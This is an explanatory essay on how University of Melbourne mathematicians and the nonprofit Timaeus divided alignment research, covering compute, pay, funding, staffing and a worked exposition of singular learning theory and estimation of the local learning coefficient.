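# University Theorists and Nonprofit Engineers in Alignment Research

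## What each side supplies, and why the work is split

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. Companies, universities and nonprofits all do it, and sometimes a university group and a nonprofit divide one line of research between them. The university contributes faculty theorists, who supply mathematics, definitions and research direction, usually with students they supervise. The nonprofit, an independent research organization, supplies research engineers, compute or both. Research engineers build and run the software and large experiments that a research question needs. Compute is processor time for training and running models, mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI.

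Suppose a professor and two doctoral students define a number meant to measure how a neural network has organized what it learned. They prove what the number equals in simple cases and check it on a network with a few hundred parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Nobody can calculate the number exactly for a language model with billions of parameters, so engineers at a nonprofit write a program to estimate it, find settings that give stable estimates, and spread the calculation over many GPUs. The resulting curves may or may not match what the professor expected. The best documented case is the partnership between mathematicians at the University of Melbourne and the nonprofit Timaeus, which began in 2023 and is based on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks.

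### What a department has and lacks

A tenured mathematician can work on a theory for years before anyone finds a use for it, and a doctoral student can give one problem most of a degree. Students are plentiful, and in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls AI safety a very hot topic among them. Academics also submit their papers to peer review, in which outside specialists look for errors before a journal or conference accepts the work. Review delays publication, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI.

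Large amounts of compute are harder for a department to get. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models and found that the median accepted paper used four GPUs. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey with the same figure for academics, 85% of whom had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs are enough for a good deal of research, but too few for the work Timaeus described in January 2026 in *Research scientist and research engineer roles*, which included scaling experiments to models of around 100 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone fill 200 gigabytes of memory. Training and many estimation methods also require gradients, which record how the model's error changes with each parameter and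 take up about as much memory again. That makes about 400 gigabytes in total. Four A100s, the most common GPUs in the papers that Hao and colleagues examined, hold 320 gigabytes between them even in the larger version.

Australian researchers face a similar shortage. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) counted 2,241 GPUs on machines that universities and research organizations ran for themselves, for more than 6,000 researchers. Sydney Informatics Hub (2025), a research facility at the University of Sydney, told the federal government that national GPU capability was "catastrophically far behind". The facility wants investment, so it has reason to put the matter strongly, but the two national supercomputing centres also reported unprecedented demand for computing time in 2026, according to Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia's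 Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*.

The importance of compute is easy to overstate. Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs behind a paper and its citations, though total processing power tracked citations more closely. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for leading conferences on language processing. In an older survey of more than four hundred AI researchers by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents said their choice of projects was limited by talent than by compute. Models have grown a great deal since then, but a department with a large cluster still needs people who can program it.

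Engineers are expensive, though how much more they earn outside universities depends on the employer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has advertised for an alignment research engineer in London at £250,000 to £270,000 before equity. No ordinary university pay scale reaches that. The University of Melbourne's *Research Software Engineer, Climate Modelling*, a three-year post open in mid-2026, paid A$125,191 to A$135,504, and the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Machine Learning Engineer*, a two-year post in Adelaide, paid under A$100,000. (An Australian dollar is worth well under a US dollar.) Higher pay also draws researchers to industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. The top 1% of earners in industry made $1.94 million in 2021, against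 $392,000 for the top 1% in academia. Researchers who left for industry earned 63% more than comparable people who changed jobs within academia, and published 65% fewer papers a year.

Nonprofits, however, have not always paid engineers more than universities have. In 2025 Timaeus offered $70,000 to $140,000 across its research and engineering roles. Princeton University's *Research Software Engineer II* (2026), a three-year post in a group that works partly on AI safety, paid $125,000 to $140,000. Nonprofit pay has since risen. Timaeus advertised up to $200,000 in spring 2026, and the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists $141,000 to $930,000 at Resolution, the larger organization that Timaeus's team helped to found that year. Pay may explain why engineers now prefer nonprofits to universities, but not why the work was originally split.

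A more likely reason is that a mathematics department has no engineering posts to fill. The Princeton post belongs to the university's research computing staff and the Melbourne one to a national weather research centre. A department usually needs a grant to create its own post, and grants have become harder to win, at least in the United States. Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%, and made about a fifth fewer new awards. They add that faculty spend time, which no budget shows, writing the proposals, assembling the teams and administering the money, so the professor who most needs an engineer gives up research time to look for one.

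Rich universities can avoid most of this. Harvard University's *Senior ML Research Engineer* was a post at the Kempner Institute, which has built one of the largest academic AI supercomputers in the world and hires senior engineers to help its scientists use it. A theorist there would have much less reason to look outside the university for help. The work is split because of what most departments can afford, not because of anything inherent to universities.

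### What a small nonprofit has and lacks

A nonprofit can create a post as soon as it has the money. In January 2026 Timaeus set an application deadline of 24 January for jobs starting by 1 March. The hiring process included a paid four-hour test, a half-hour call, a half-hour technical interview and reference checks. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley with more than 40 staff, describes a similar process in its advertisement *Research Engineer*: a 72-minute programming test, two interviews and a paid trial of up to a week. Nonprofits plausibly hire faster than universities, but the university advertisements give no timetable to compare. Nonprofit staff also have no courses to teach, and Timaeus promised most of them only two or three hours of scheduled meetings a week.

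Timaeus also has trouble offering job security. It tied its January 2026 posts to particular grants lasting six months to a year and could not commit to anything longer until it confirmed more funding. The universities do better, since the engineers at Princeton and Melbourne had three years. Short grants suit a well-defined piece of software but are a poor fit for theory, because a proof may take longer than the grant.

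Senior theorists are the other shortage. By spring 2026 Timaeus had about 20 people and was recruiting theorists, preferably with doctorates. It was also launching a fellowship for tenured faculty and senior researchers who would keep their existing positions, which suggests it had fewer senior mathematicians than it wanted. A small nonprofit also risks becoming insular. Transformer, whose main funder also supports Timaeus, argues that safety researchers who publish quickly and mostly for one another lose outside scrutiny and, as a result, some public trust. A university partner who still submits papers to journals and conferences can restore some of both.

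Neither side has the resources of a large company. Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to United Nations University. A nonprofit gives a university department the ability to run demanding experiments on models that others have trained and released.

### Four forms of support

Outside help for a theorist can consist of compute alone. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot, a US government programme, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. Companies also give credits. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a paper on how such funding shapes science, discloses that its authors received credits from OpenAI. A theorist who receives only compute still needs students to write the code. That may partly explain why researchers at the most research-intensive US universities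 used roughly three quarters of the computing time on shared national machines from 2014 to 2023, although those universities also have more people who need it.

An institution can instead lend engineers to a project. Harvard University's *Senior Research Software Engineer* works on several faculty-led projects, rather than for a single laboratory, under an alliance with Amazon's cloud business. Princeton's AI Lab advertised a comparable post in May 2026, in another *Research Software Engineer II* listing. A nonprofit can similarly lend an engineer to a professor at another institution. The professor chooses the question, and the engineer moves on when the software works. The project can then easily lose what the engineer learned about where the theory fits badly.

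In a jointly led research programme, the professor and the nonprofit's researchers choose the questions together and work on them for years. The main example is the collaboration between Melbourne and Timaeus. The engineers can propose experiments the theorist did not ask for, and the theorist can ask for tools that would not be worth building for a single paper.

Finally, the professor may found the nonprofit, which puts theory and engineering under one management and makes the professor responsible for payroll and fundraising. A well-known commercial precedent dates from 2013, when Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold Google a startup that had grown out of his laboratory and joined the company with two of his graduate students, as Akcigit and colleagues recount. Unlike many who join companies, a nonprofit founder need not stop publishing openly, but the university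 may still lose a teacher.

### Two claims and how to test them

The same partnership could speed up results and still leave theory and experiment poorly connected. Supporters can argue that theorists with engineers and compute at hand get from a theorem to a measurement sooner than they would in a department alone. A sceptic can argue that the theorists who understand the proofs leave the models to engineers, who do not need the proofs to run them.

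Dated milestones are the best evidence on speed. Preprints and code repositories usually record when a definition appeared, when someone first estimated the quantity on a toy network and then on a language model, and when the models grew tenfold. The claim that engineers speed up the work would be supported if these intervals were shorter after engineers arrived than they were for the same theorist before, or than they were for a similar group without engineers. Intervals as long as before would count against it, and so would a run of papers that all repeat one measurement on slightly different models. First authors who answered the survey by Hao and colleagues reported a median project length of 123 days, but this is only a rough yardstick. Respondents reported the lengths from memory, and their projects covered large models in general, with few likely to have begun with a theorem. Hardware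 and software also improved for everyone over the same years, so engineers don't deserve all the credit for a faster pace after 2023.

Integration, the degree to which experiments test the theory and their results change it, is harder to date. The best evidence of it is a prediction that could have failed. The theory has to specify a value, a direction or an order of events before the run, and a rival explanation has to imply something different. An experiment that uses the theory's vocabulary but would have looked equally successful whatever the result does not test the theory. Evidence that results change the theory would be a definition, an assumption or a theorem that the theorists revised because a measurement contradicted the theory. Engineers who adjust an estimation program until its output looks stable have usefully improved the instrument, but they have not changed the theory.

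Contribution statements, which list who did each part of the work on a paper, are relevant to both claims. They are better evidence than a list of authors. The accepted papers that Hao and colleagues studied had a median of five authors, while the first authors they surveyed reported a median of four actual contributors. If the statements list engineers as having built the software for the early measurements, the case that they saved time is stronger. If the same names appear under both proofs and experiments, at least some people worked on both sides. Two separate sets of names would be consistent with the sceptic's view but wouldn't prove it, since colleagues who meet every week can change each other's minds in ways the statement doesn't record.

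## How Melbourne mathematicians and Timaeus organized the work

Researchers at the University of Melbourne were studying singular learning theory (SLT) before Timaeus, their nonprofit partner, existed. The statistician Susan Wei joined the university in 2018. According to her curriculum vitae, she and the mathematician Daniel Murfet began jointly supervising a doctoral student, Edmund Lau, in 2020. In 2022, Wei and Murfet published a paper with four colleagues on deep neural networks as singular models, the kind that SLT describes. Wei also had public funding from 2020 to 2023, through an early-career award from the Australian Research Council.

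The plan to use SLT for alignment grew out of seminars at metauni, an online learning community that Murfet had founded as a side project. The seminars led to his first sketch of how the theory might help. Jesse Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then explained SLT to alignment researchers in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology startup, and Gietelink Oldenziel was a doctoral student at University College London. In June 2023 the two of them and Murfet held a summit on SLT and alignment in Berkeley, which about 40 people attended in person and 140 online. Planning for Timaeus began the same month.

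### The first grant

The founders had no other funding when they applied for money through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. They proposed six months of work to find out whether developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training, was worth pursuing. They planned to measure their output in papers for conferences and journals. The proposal named four core members: Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, another physics graduate and former chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm.

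Timaeus launched on 22 October 2023, according to its *Latest News*. It put the Manifund grant at $142,000 in its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum and its initial budget at $145,000 in its review of 2024. The difference may be rounding or a small extra gift. Either sum would have paid two people for a year at $70,000 each, the bottom of the salary range Timaeus advertised in 2025. The founders wrote that they could use another $500,000 and hoped to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024.

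Ashgro acted as fiscal sponsor for Timaeus, so Timaeus did not have to set up its own charity first. A fiscal sponsor is an existing legal entity that receives a project's grants and handles its accounts, keeping part of each grant as a fee. This arrangement can help a new group start work sooner.

The first donors included people who already knew the team. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and one of the four people who led the grant, advised Timaeus and had supervised Hoogland in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment research. The grant is therefore weak evidence that outsiders found the theory convincing, though such ties are common in a small field and may have helped Hubinger judge Hoogland's ability.

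### Was Murfet the research director?

Timaeus published its announcement on two forums and described Murfet's role differently on each. On the Effective Altruism Forum, it listed him as research director and part of the core team. On LessWrong, it listed a core team of three that did not include him, and credited him with establishing the research agenda Timaeus was contributing to.

The LessWrong text is probably the later one, because it lists one collaborator, Jake Mendel, at the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, while the other version still lists him as an independent researcher. The LessWrong text also omits a plan to pilot a course at Melbourne in late 2024 on "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety", modelled on graduate courses in mathematical physics. Timaeus seems to have revised the announcement to distance itself somewhat from the university, though neither version gives a reason.

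Murfet behaved like a founder, whatever his title. When a reader on LessWrong asked what Timaeus needed besides money, he replied that he had plenty of experience supervising students and running an academic group, but that "scientific institution building is a next-level problem." He was taking advice from colleagues at Melbourne, but Timaeus was not a purely academic organization and "their experience does not cover all the hard parts." He hoped to hear from people who had done work that mathematics departments rarely do, whether running research groups spread over several places, founding scientific institutions, or balancing basic research with product development.

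Timaeus still treated Murfet as an outside partner through 2024. Its first progress report, from February 2024, listed a core team of three and described Murfet's group as a close collaborator. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a Timaeus funding proposal from mid-2024, Hoogland and his colleagues credited Murfet with originating the agenda and described him as senior author on many of their papers, but gave his affiliation as the University of Melbourne. The proposal's budget has no line for payments to the university, so Melbourne presumably went on paying his salary. So in 2023 and 2024 Murfet led the research from a university job. In his MATS profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he dates his move from academia to Timaeus to early 2025.

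### Who worked where

At its launch, Timaeus had a small staff with broad jobs. Hoogland was executive director, van Wingerden ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. Timaeus had just hired its first research assistants, starting with George Wang and Sai Niranjan, and none of these five had the title of engineer.

Murfet and Wei were at Melbourne, as were five doctoral students whom Timaeus listed as collaborators: Lau, Zhongtian Chen, Ben Gerraty, Rohan Hitchcock and Will Troiani. The university therefore had more people involved than the nonprofit did, although the students also had theses to write. It had also done more of the early research. Timaeus acknowledged in February 2024 that the first two papers in its progress report were mostly or entirely complete before the launch. Those papers are evidence of what the Melbourne group could do with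 a few outside collaborators, and only later work can show whether Timaeus made the group faster.

University staff also had other duties. In 2024 Wei taught one of two streams of a probability course with 500 students, and over the years she had sat on committees for hiring, scholarships, diversity and the undergraduate programme. She spent part of 2024 as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind in Sydney, then left Murfet's department to become an associate professor at Monash University, also in Melbourne, but stayed involved in the research. On her website, *Susan Wei*, she still counts herself part of the Melbourne Deep Learning Group, and she and Murfet were among the organizers of a six-week programme on the mathematics of AI safety in Sydney in late 2025.

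By February 2024 Timaeus had six people: the three core members, two research assistants and a research lead. In mid-2024 it had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff. It ended the year with about eight and expected to grow to as many as twelve.

### Seminars, a chat server and retreats

Timaeus called itself remote-first, and its staff and collaborators met mainly in online seminars and on Discord, a group chat service. They invited anyone interested in developmental interpretability to join the server and published lists of open problems and project ideas for newcomers. A student in Melbourne could therefore find collaborators without waiting for a formal agreement between the university and Timaeus.

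They also met in person often, at least in the first year. After the Berkeley summit, they met for a retreat in Amsterdam in September 2023, a hackathon in Melbourne in October and a conference in Oxford in November. Collaborators at the University of Amsterdam helped organize the retreat. The Oxford conference lasted seven days and drew academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. Two further days were only for senior researchers, whom Timaeus introduced to long-term open problems in part of its agenda. Timaeus was trying to recruit mathematicians and scientists to the subject as well as finish its own projects.

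Another point of contact was devinterp, a software package that Timaeus published with documentation and introductory notebooks for the techniques in the early papers. It let the students and research assistants run the same program instead of each writing their own. Shared code makes it easier for people to check each other's measurements, though it doesn't guarantee that they understand the theory behind it.

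The partners also had to decide what to publish. At the launch, a reader raised the concern that a better understanding of neural networks could help companies build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to make them safe. A member of the team replied that Timaeus did not publish by default and would decide project by project, but that its current projects posed no significant risk. A stricter rule would have been awkward for the Melbourne students, who needed publications and theses that examiners could read.

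Outsiders can't easily judge how well these arrangements worked. In mid-2024 Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, the Berkeley nonprofit, wrote on Manifund that the team had come together quickly and was collaborating well. He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally about once a month and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office. He had not studied the research in depth, and he was sceptical of such approaches because he had seen other theoretically attractive accounts of neural networks explain rather little. His comment is favourable evidence about the organization from someone with a small stake in it, but it doesn't establish whether SLT is valuable.

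### What was in short supply

In February 2024, Timaeus said it needed senior researchers, compute and money. The senior researchers would set directions and lead projects. The compute would let the team repeat experiments faster and move to larger models, and the team aimed to reach GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by the end of the year. Timaeus had enough money to last until October and was paying "well below standard rates" for AI safety research. Staff accepted the low pay because they believed in the mission, but Timaeus expected to eventually lose excellent researchers because of it.

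The partnership gave Timaeus access to senior theorists, but it still lacked enough people with the experience of Murfet and Wei, who were available only for the time their university jobs left them. Engineers were not on the list of what it lacked, though one would expect them to come first if the nonprofit's purpose had been to supply engineering to theorists who already had plenty of ideas.

Money came from several funders in fairly small amounts. By the middle of 2024 Timaeus had raised $800,000 from Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, enough to last until 1 January 2025. It then asked donors on Manifund for another $670,000 to cover eight months of projects on practical safety questions. The budget shows what a nonprofit of this size spent money on:

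| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Researchers and research assistants (3.4 full-time equivalents) | $355,000 |
| Core team and support staff (1.8 full-time equivalents) | $145,000 |
| Fiscal sponsorship and a reserve | $85,000 |
| Compute | $55,000 |
| Travel and research retreats | $30,000 |

Salaries made up about three quarters of the total and compute about 8%. Timaeus planned to spend nearly three times as much on its core team and support staff as on compute, so at this stage the university group was mainly gaining colleagues rather than computing power.

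Donors gave $80,680, or 12% of what Timaeus had asked for. Hoogland closed the project in August 2026 and reported that Timaeus had not tried to complete all four planned projects, partly for lack of money and partly because its priorities had changed. It never built its proposed detector for hidden backdoors, for example, although another researcher later completed a similar project. Other funders kept the organization running, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

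Timaeus was in a much better financial position by early 2025, when it reported about $2.5 million in funding for the year. This was roughly seventeen times its funding at launch, although the founders had planned the first grant to cover only six months. Its staff had doubled over the same period. Timaeus could now plan for a year at a time, but its job notices from January 2026 show that it still could not offer everyone long contracts.

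### Students and assistants who moved between the two

Lau stayed on the university side throughout his doctorate, supervised by Wei and Murfet, and Timaeus listed him as a collaborator. He was the first author of the 2023 paper that gave the programme its main measurement, and he later worked on larger estimates with Zach Furman, a research assistant at Timaeus. By November 2025 he had joined the UK AI Security Institute, where he played a leading part in its call for research on learning theory, according to Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*. In Sydney that month, he presented thesis work from a paper that the AI Security Institute had funded.

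Furman went the other way, from the nonprofit to the university. He was an independent researcher at the launch, and Timaeus had hired him by February 2024. In *Zachary Furman*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, he later gave the University of Melbourne as his organization. He once worked in the aerospace industry, and he compares judging an AI model's safety by intuition to estimating an aircraft's safe cargo load by eye. His move suggests that the university still had something to offer someone who already worked at the nonprofit.

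Liam Carroll's funding is the best documented. He finished a master's degree at Melbourne in 2021 with a thesis under Murfet on phase transitions in neural networks, two years before Timaeus made the same subject its first project. According to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*, he then worked independently with money from Lightspeed Grants, a philanthropic fund. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll credits Lightspeed with supporting a post he wrote with Lau to explain one of the Melbourne papers. He next worked on SLT at Gradient Institute, an independent nonprofit in Sydney that advises Australian companies and government on AI. Timaeus, also a nonprofit, paid part of the cost.

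Hitchcock's work shows that the collaboration reached beyond the mathematics department. According to the University of Melbourne's *Rohan Hitchcock*, his doctoral supervisor is Jonathan Manton, a professor in electrical engineering, and his thesis is on machine learning for simulating systems of particles. He nevertheless worked on a central technical problem for SLT in *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), which compared the algorithms researchers use to take SLT's measurements. The current version of the paper lists his affiliations as Resolution (Timaeus's successor), the university, and CSIRO (Australia's national science agency).

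Troiani remained closest to pure theory. At the launch he was a doctoral student at both Melbourne and Université Sorbonne Paris Nord. In 2025 he and Murfet published a paper that treats computer programs as points on a geometric surface, and he spoke about it at the Sydney programme that November. His work needed mathematicians more than engineers, and it continued after Murfet left for Timaeus.

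Matthew Farrugia-Roberts's page at the University of Oxford lists a master's degree in computer science from Melbourne, a research assistantship in Cambridge, a post as research associate at Timaeus and, from 2024, a doctorate at Oxford.

These careers suggest that the mathematics and the software work were not divided between two separate groups. Carroll and Farrugia-Roberts both studied at Melbourne before working on experiments with Timaeus staff, and Hitchcock worked on both the theory and practice of sampling. However, Timaeus chose to name these people as collaborators, and their later work is easy to follow. Students who tried the subject and gave it up would be much harder to find.

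### Reporting lines after 2024

The formal division between engineers and scientists came later. When Timaeus advertised for researchers and engineers at the start of 2025, van Wingerden was still director of operations and finances. In May it advertised for a director of operations. By August, when it was looking for a research engineer, van Wingerden had become director of engineering, and the new engineer would report to him. Timaeus probably wanted someone else to take over his administrative work so that he could run a technical team.

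According to a notice Timaeus published in January 2026, engineers reported to van Wingerden and scientists to Murfet, who was by then director of research. Scientists on a particular project reported to its leader. Each group had its own weekly planning meeting. Engineers needed a bachelor's degree and a strong background in software, while scientists needed a graduate degree or its equivalent and a strong background in mathematics.

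Working habits changed less, and staff still worked remotely with flexible hours and met for retreats twice a year. In August 2025 Timaeus had said it would encourage people to move near hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London within six months. By January it had softened this policy, offering the hubs to those who preferred to work in person.

The duties in the January notice overlapped more than the reporting lines did. Scientists had to run their own experiments, on anything from toy systems with hundreds of parameters to models with tens of billions, and keep detailed logs. Engineers had to build and maintain the research software and work with scientists to turn theoretical ideas into tools. A scientist who runs the experiment is likely to notice when a result does not fit the theory. The engineers had less reason to notice this, since Timaeus asked applicants for both roles only for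 some familiarity with its research, not deep knowledge of SLT.

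## How a theorem became a measurement

The Melbourne mathematicians and Timaeus mainly measure the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is how freely a trained network's parameters can change near their current values before its error rises noticeably. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe proved the theorems behind it years before anyone applied them to a large network. To turn the theorems into a program that could run on millions of parameters, the Melbourne group had to replace several exact quantities with approximations, not all of which are justified by a proof.

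### Singular learning theory

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the data. If a network has only two parameters, one can draw its loss as the height of a surface above a flat map of their possible values. This surface is called the loss landscape, and training moves the network downhill on it. A language model's loss landscape has billions of directions instead of two.

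Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which different parameter settings always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction from the best setting. Neural networks are singular, meaning they break at least one of these conditions. For example, if a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, the settings (1, 6) and (2, 3) both multiply the input by six. So does every other setting on the curve w₁w₂ = 6, so the loss is the same all along it. Something similar happens in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers alone and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights and biases that feed one layer and halving the weights that lead out of it doesn't change the network's outputs.

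A landscape is degenerate where the parameters can change in some direction with little or no effect on the loss. The amount of degeneracy varies even within one network's landscape.

Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) describes Bayesian learning in such models. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all the parameter settings instead of choosing one. It starts with a distribution called the prior and shifts probability towards the settings that fit the data, which produces the posterior. In a regular model with plenty of data, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the best setting. In a singular model it generally doesn't, and Watanabe used algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, to work out what happens instead.

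### Volume near a minimum

Take a local minimum w*, a setting with no lower loss nearby, and draw a small ball around it. The quantity V(ε) is the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. The loss here is the population loss L, an average over everything the data source could produce and not just the training examples. Watanabe found that as ε approaches zero,

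V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, m is a positive whole number and log is the natural logarithm. The exponent λ is the LLC. The proof depends on a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka from 1964, which makes it possible to change coordinates so that the excess loss near any point becomes essentially a product of powers. Watanabe originally defined the coefficient for the whole parameter space. The paper that introduced the local version is now called *The Local Learning Coefficient*, by Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023).

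Two landscapes, each with two parameters, show how the exponent works. The first is a round bowl, L = w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to ε¹, so λ = 1.

In the second landscape, L = w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero wherever either parameter is zero, so the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes. Suppose both parameters lie between −1 and 1. For a given w₂, the loss stays below ε as long as w₁ is within √ε/w₂² of zero. When w₂ is within ε^(1/4) of zero, that limit is greater than 1, so every allowed value of w₁ qualifies. This strip has an area of 4ε^(1/4), and the rest of the cross adds 4ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), for a total of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4.

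With ε at 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross 0.76, out of 4 for the whole square. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the disc by a factor of 10,000 but the cross by a factor of only about ten. A lower λ therefore means more degeneracy and a larger volume of nearly perfect settings near the minimum. Each halving of the tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying the smaller region takes about λ more bits.

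In both cases m = 1, so the logarithmic factor disappears. The factor remains for L = w₁²w₂², where the two parameters have equal exponents, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, as it is for the bowl. In a singular model, d/2 is only an upper limit. Researchers have often used the curvature of the loss at a minimum to measure how broad the minimum is, but curvature can't replace λ. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) compares w₁²w₂⁴ with w₁⁴ + w₂⁴. Both have zero curvature at the origin, but λ is 1/4 for the first and 1/2 for the second. Curvature also changes when a network is rewritten in an equivalent form, for instance by doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's. Lau and his co-authors proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

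The LLC measures complexity for one particular model, so a low LLC does not mean that a network has learned something simple in an absolute sense. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, built a model with one parameter w that computes w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁, and λ is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes the far more complicated f₂, but λ is only 1/16, because small changes in w have almost no effect there. Furman and Lau thought the LLC might mean something more general for neural networks, whose parameters do more than blend two ready-made functions, but they left the question for future work.

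### From a volume to an average

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with millions of parameters. The way around this starts from the free energy, a quantity that indicates how much of the posterior lies near w*. To calculate it, one adds up exp(−nLₙ(w)) over all the settings in the ball, weighted by the prior, and takes minus the logarithm of the total. Here n is the number of training examples and Lₙ is the average loss on them. Watanabe's theorem then says that

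Fₙ = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

A rough argument shows where λ comes from. Relative to its value at w*, exp(−nL(w)) is close to 1 where the excess loss is below 1/n and falls quickly towards zero elsewhere. The total is therefore about exp(−nL(w*)) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) is about c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm of this product gives the terms in the theorem.

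The theorem holds when w* has the lowest loss in the ball, no parameter setting in the ball with the same loss is more degenerate, and the model's errors meet a technical condition on how widely they vary. This last condition is always met if some parameter setting reproduces the data source exactly.

The expansion also explains why the Melbourne group wanted to measure λ. Suppose one region of the landscape has an LLC of 20, and another has an LLC of 70 but a loss that is 0.01 lower. For the second region, the first term is lower by 0.01n and the second is higher by 50 log n. With 50,000 examples, these differences are 500 and 541, so the posterior favours the simpler region. With 60,000, they are 600 and 550, and most of the posterior moves to the more complex one. A Bayesian learner can therefore switch abruptly from one solution to another as data accumulates. Ordinary training isn't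 Bayesian, however. Furman and Lau noted that the LLC's influence on what a model tends to learn has a rigorous basis only for Bayesian learning, though they suspected that it extends to gradient descent.

In principle one could subtract nLₙ(w*) from the free energy, divide by log n and get λ, but the free energy is itself a sum over a space with millions of dimensions. In 2013 Watanabe proved that, up to smaller terms, an average of the loss can take its place. The average is over a flattened version of the posterior, with weights proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w)) times the prior. The number β is the inverse temperature, a term from physics, and Watanabe set it to 1/log n. Applied near w*, his result gives the estimator

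λ̂ = nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n

where E is the average over the flattened posterior and the hat on λ marks an estimate.

The volume formula helps explain why this works. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, settings with an excess loss close to ε occupy a volume proportional to ε^(λ−1), and each has a weight proportional to exp(−nβε). The average excess loss under those weights is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ. This derivation leaves out the logarithmic factor and the difference between the training loss and the population loss.

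Convergence is slow even with perfect averages. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) proves that a closely related estimator, which compares averages at two temperatures, approaches the true coefficient with an error that shrinks like 1/√(log n). At that rate, someone with a million examples would need 10²⁴ to halve the error. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues later proved in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) that a local estimator of the same type converges over a fixed neighbourhood.

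### The restraint and the sampler

A program cannot easily stay within a fixed ball in a space with millions of dimensions. The Melbourne group replaced the ball's hard boundary with a Gaussian restraint, a factor of exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the weights w to the minimum w*. Weights far from w* remain possible but become unlikely, and a larger γ makes them less likely. Lau and colleagues conjectured that the coefficient obtained with this restraint is the true LLC.

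If γ is too small, the program may drift into a region where the loss is lower than at w* and return a negative LLC, which is impossible for a true minimum. If γ is too large, the restraint outweighs the loss, and the result carries little information about the landscape. For difficult cases, the paper recommends keeping γ between 1 and 10 and running the program longer with smaller steps.

The program also needs a sampler, an algorithm that draws parameter settings from the weighted distribution so that it can average their losses. The group chose stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added. It starts at w* and repeats a short routine:

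1. Pick a small random batch of training examples and calculate which way the loss falls fastest on that batch.
2. Move the parameters a small step in that direction, with a pull back towards w*.
3. Add random noise to every parameter and record the batch's loss.

The early steps are discarded because the process needs time to spread out from its starting point. The average loss over the later steps estimates E[Lₙ(w)]. Each step takes about as much computation as one step of training, so anyone with enough computing power to train a network can usually sample around it. More careful samplers use the whole dataset at every step and reject some proposed moves to correct numerical errors. SGLD does neither, which makes it faster but loses their guarantee of unbiased samples.

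The theory concerns a minimum of the population loss, but nobody knows where that is, so the program makes another substitution and starts from wherever training ended. It therefore uses the same data twice, first to find that point and then to measure the loss landscape around it. Lau and his co-authors saw no harm from this in their experiments.

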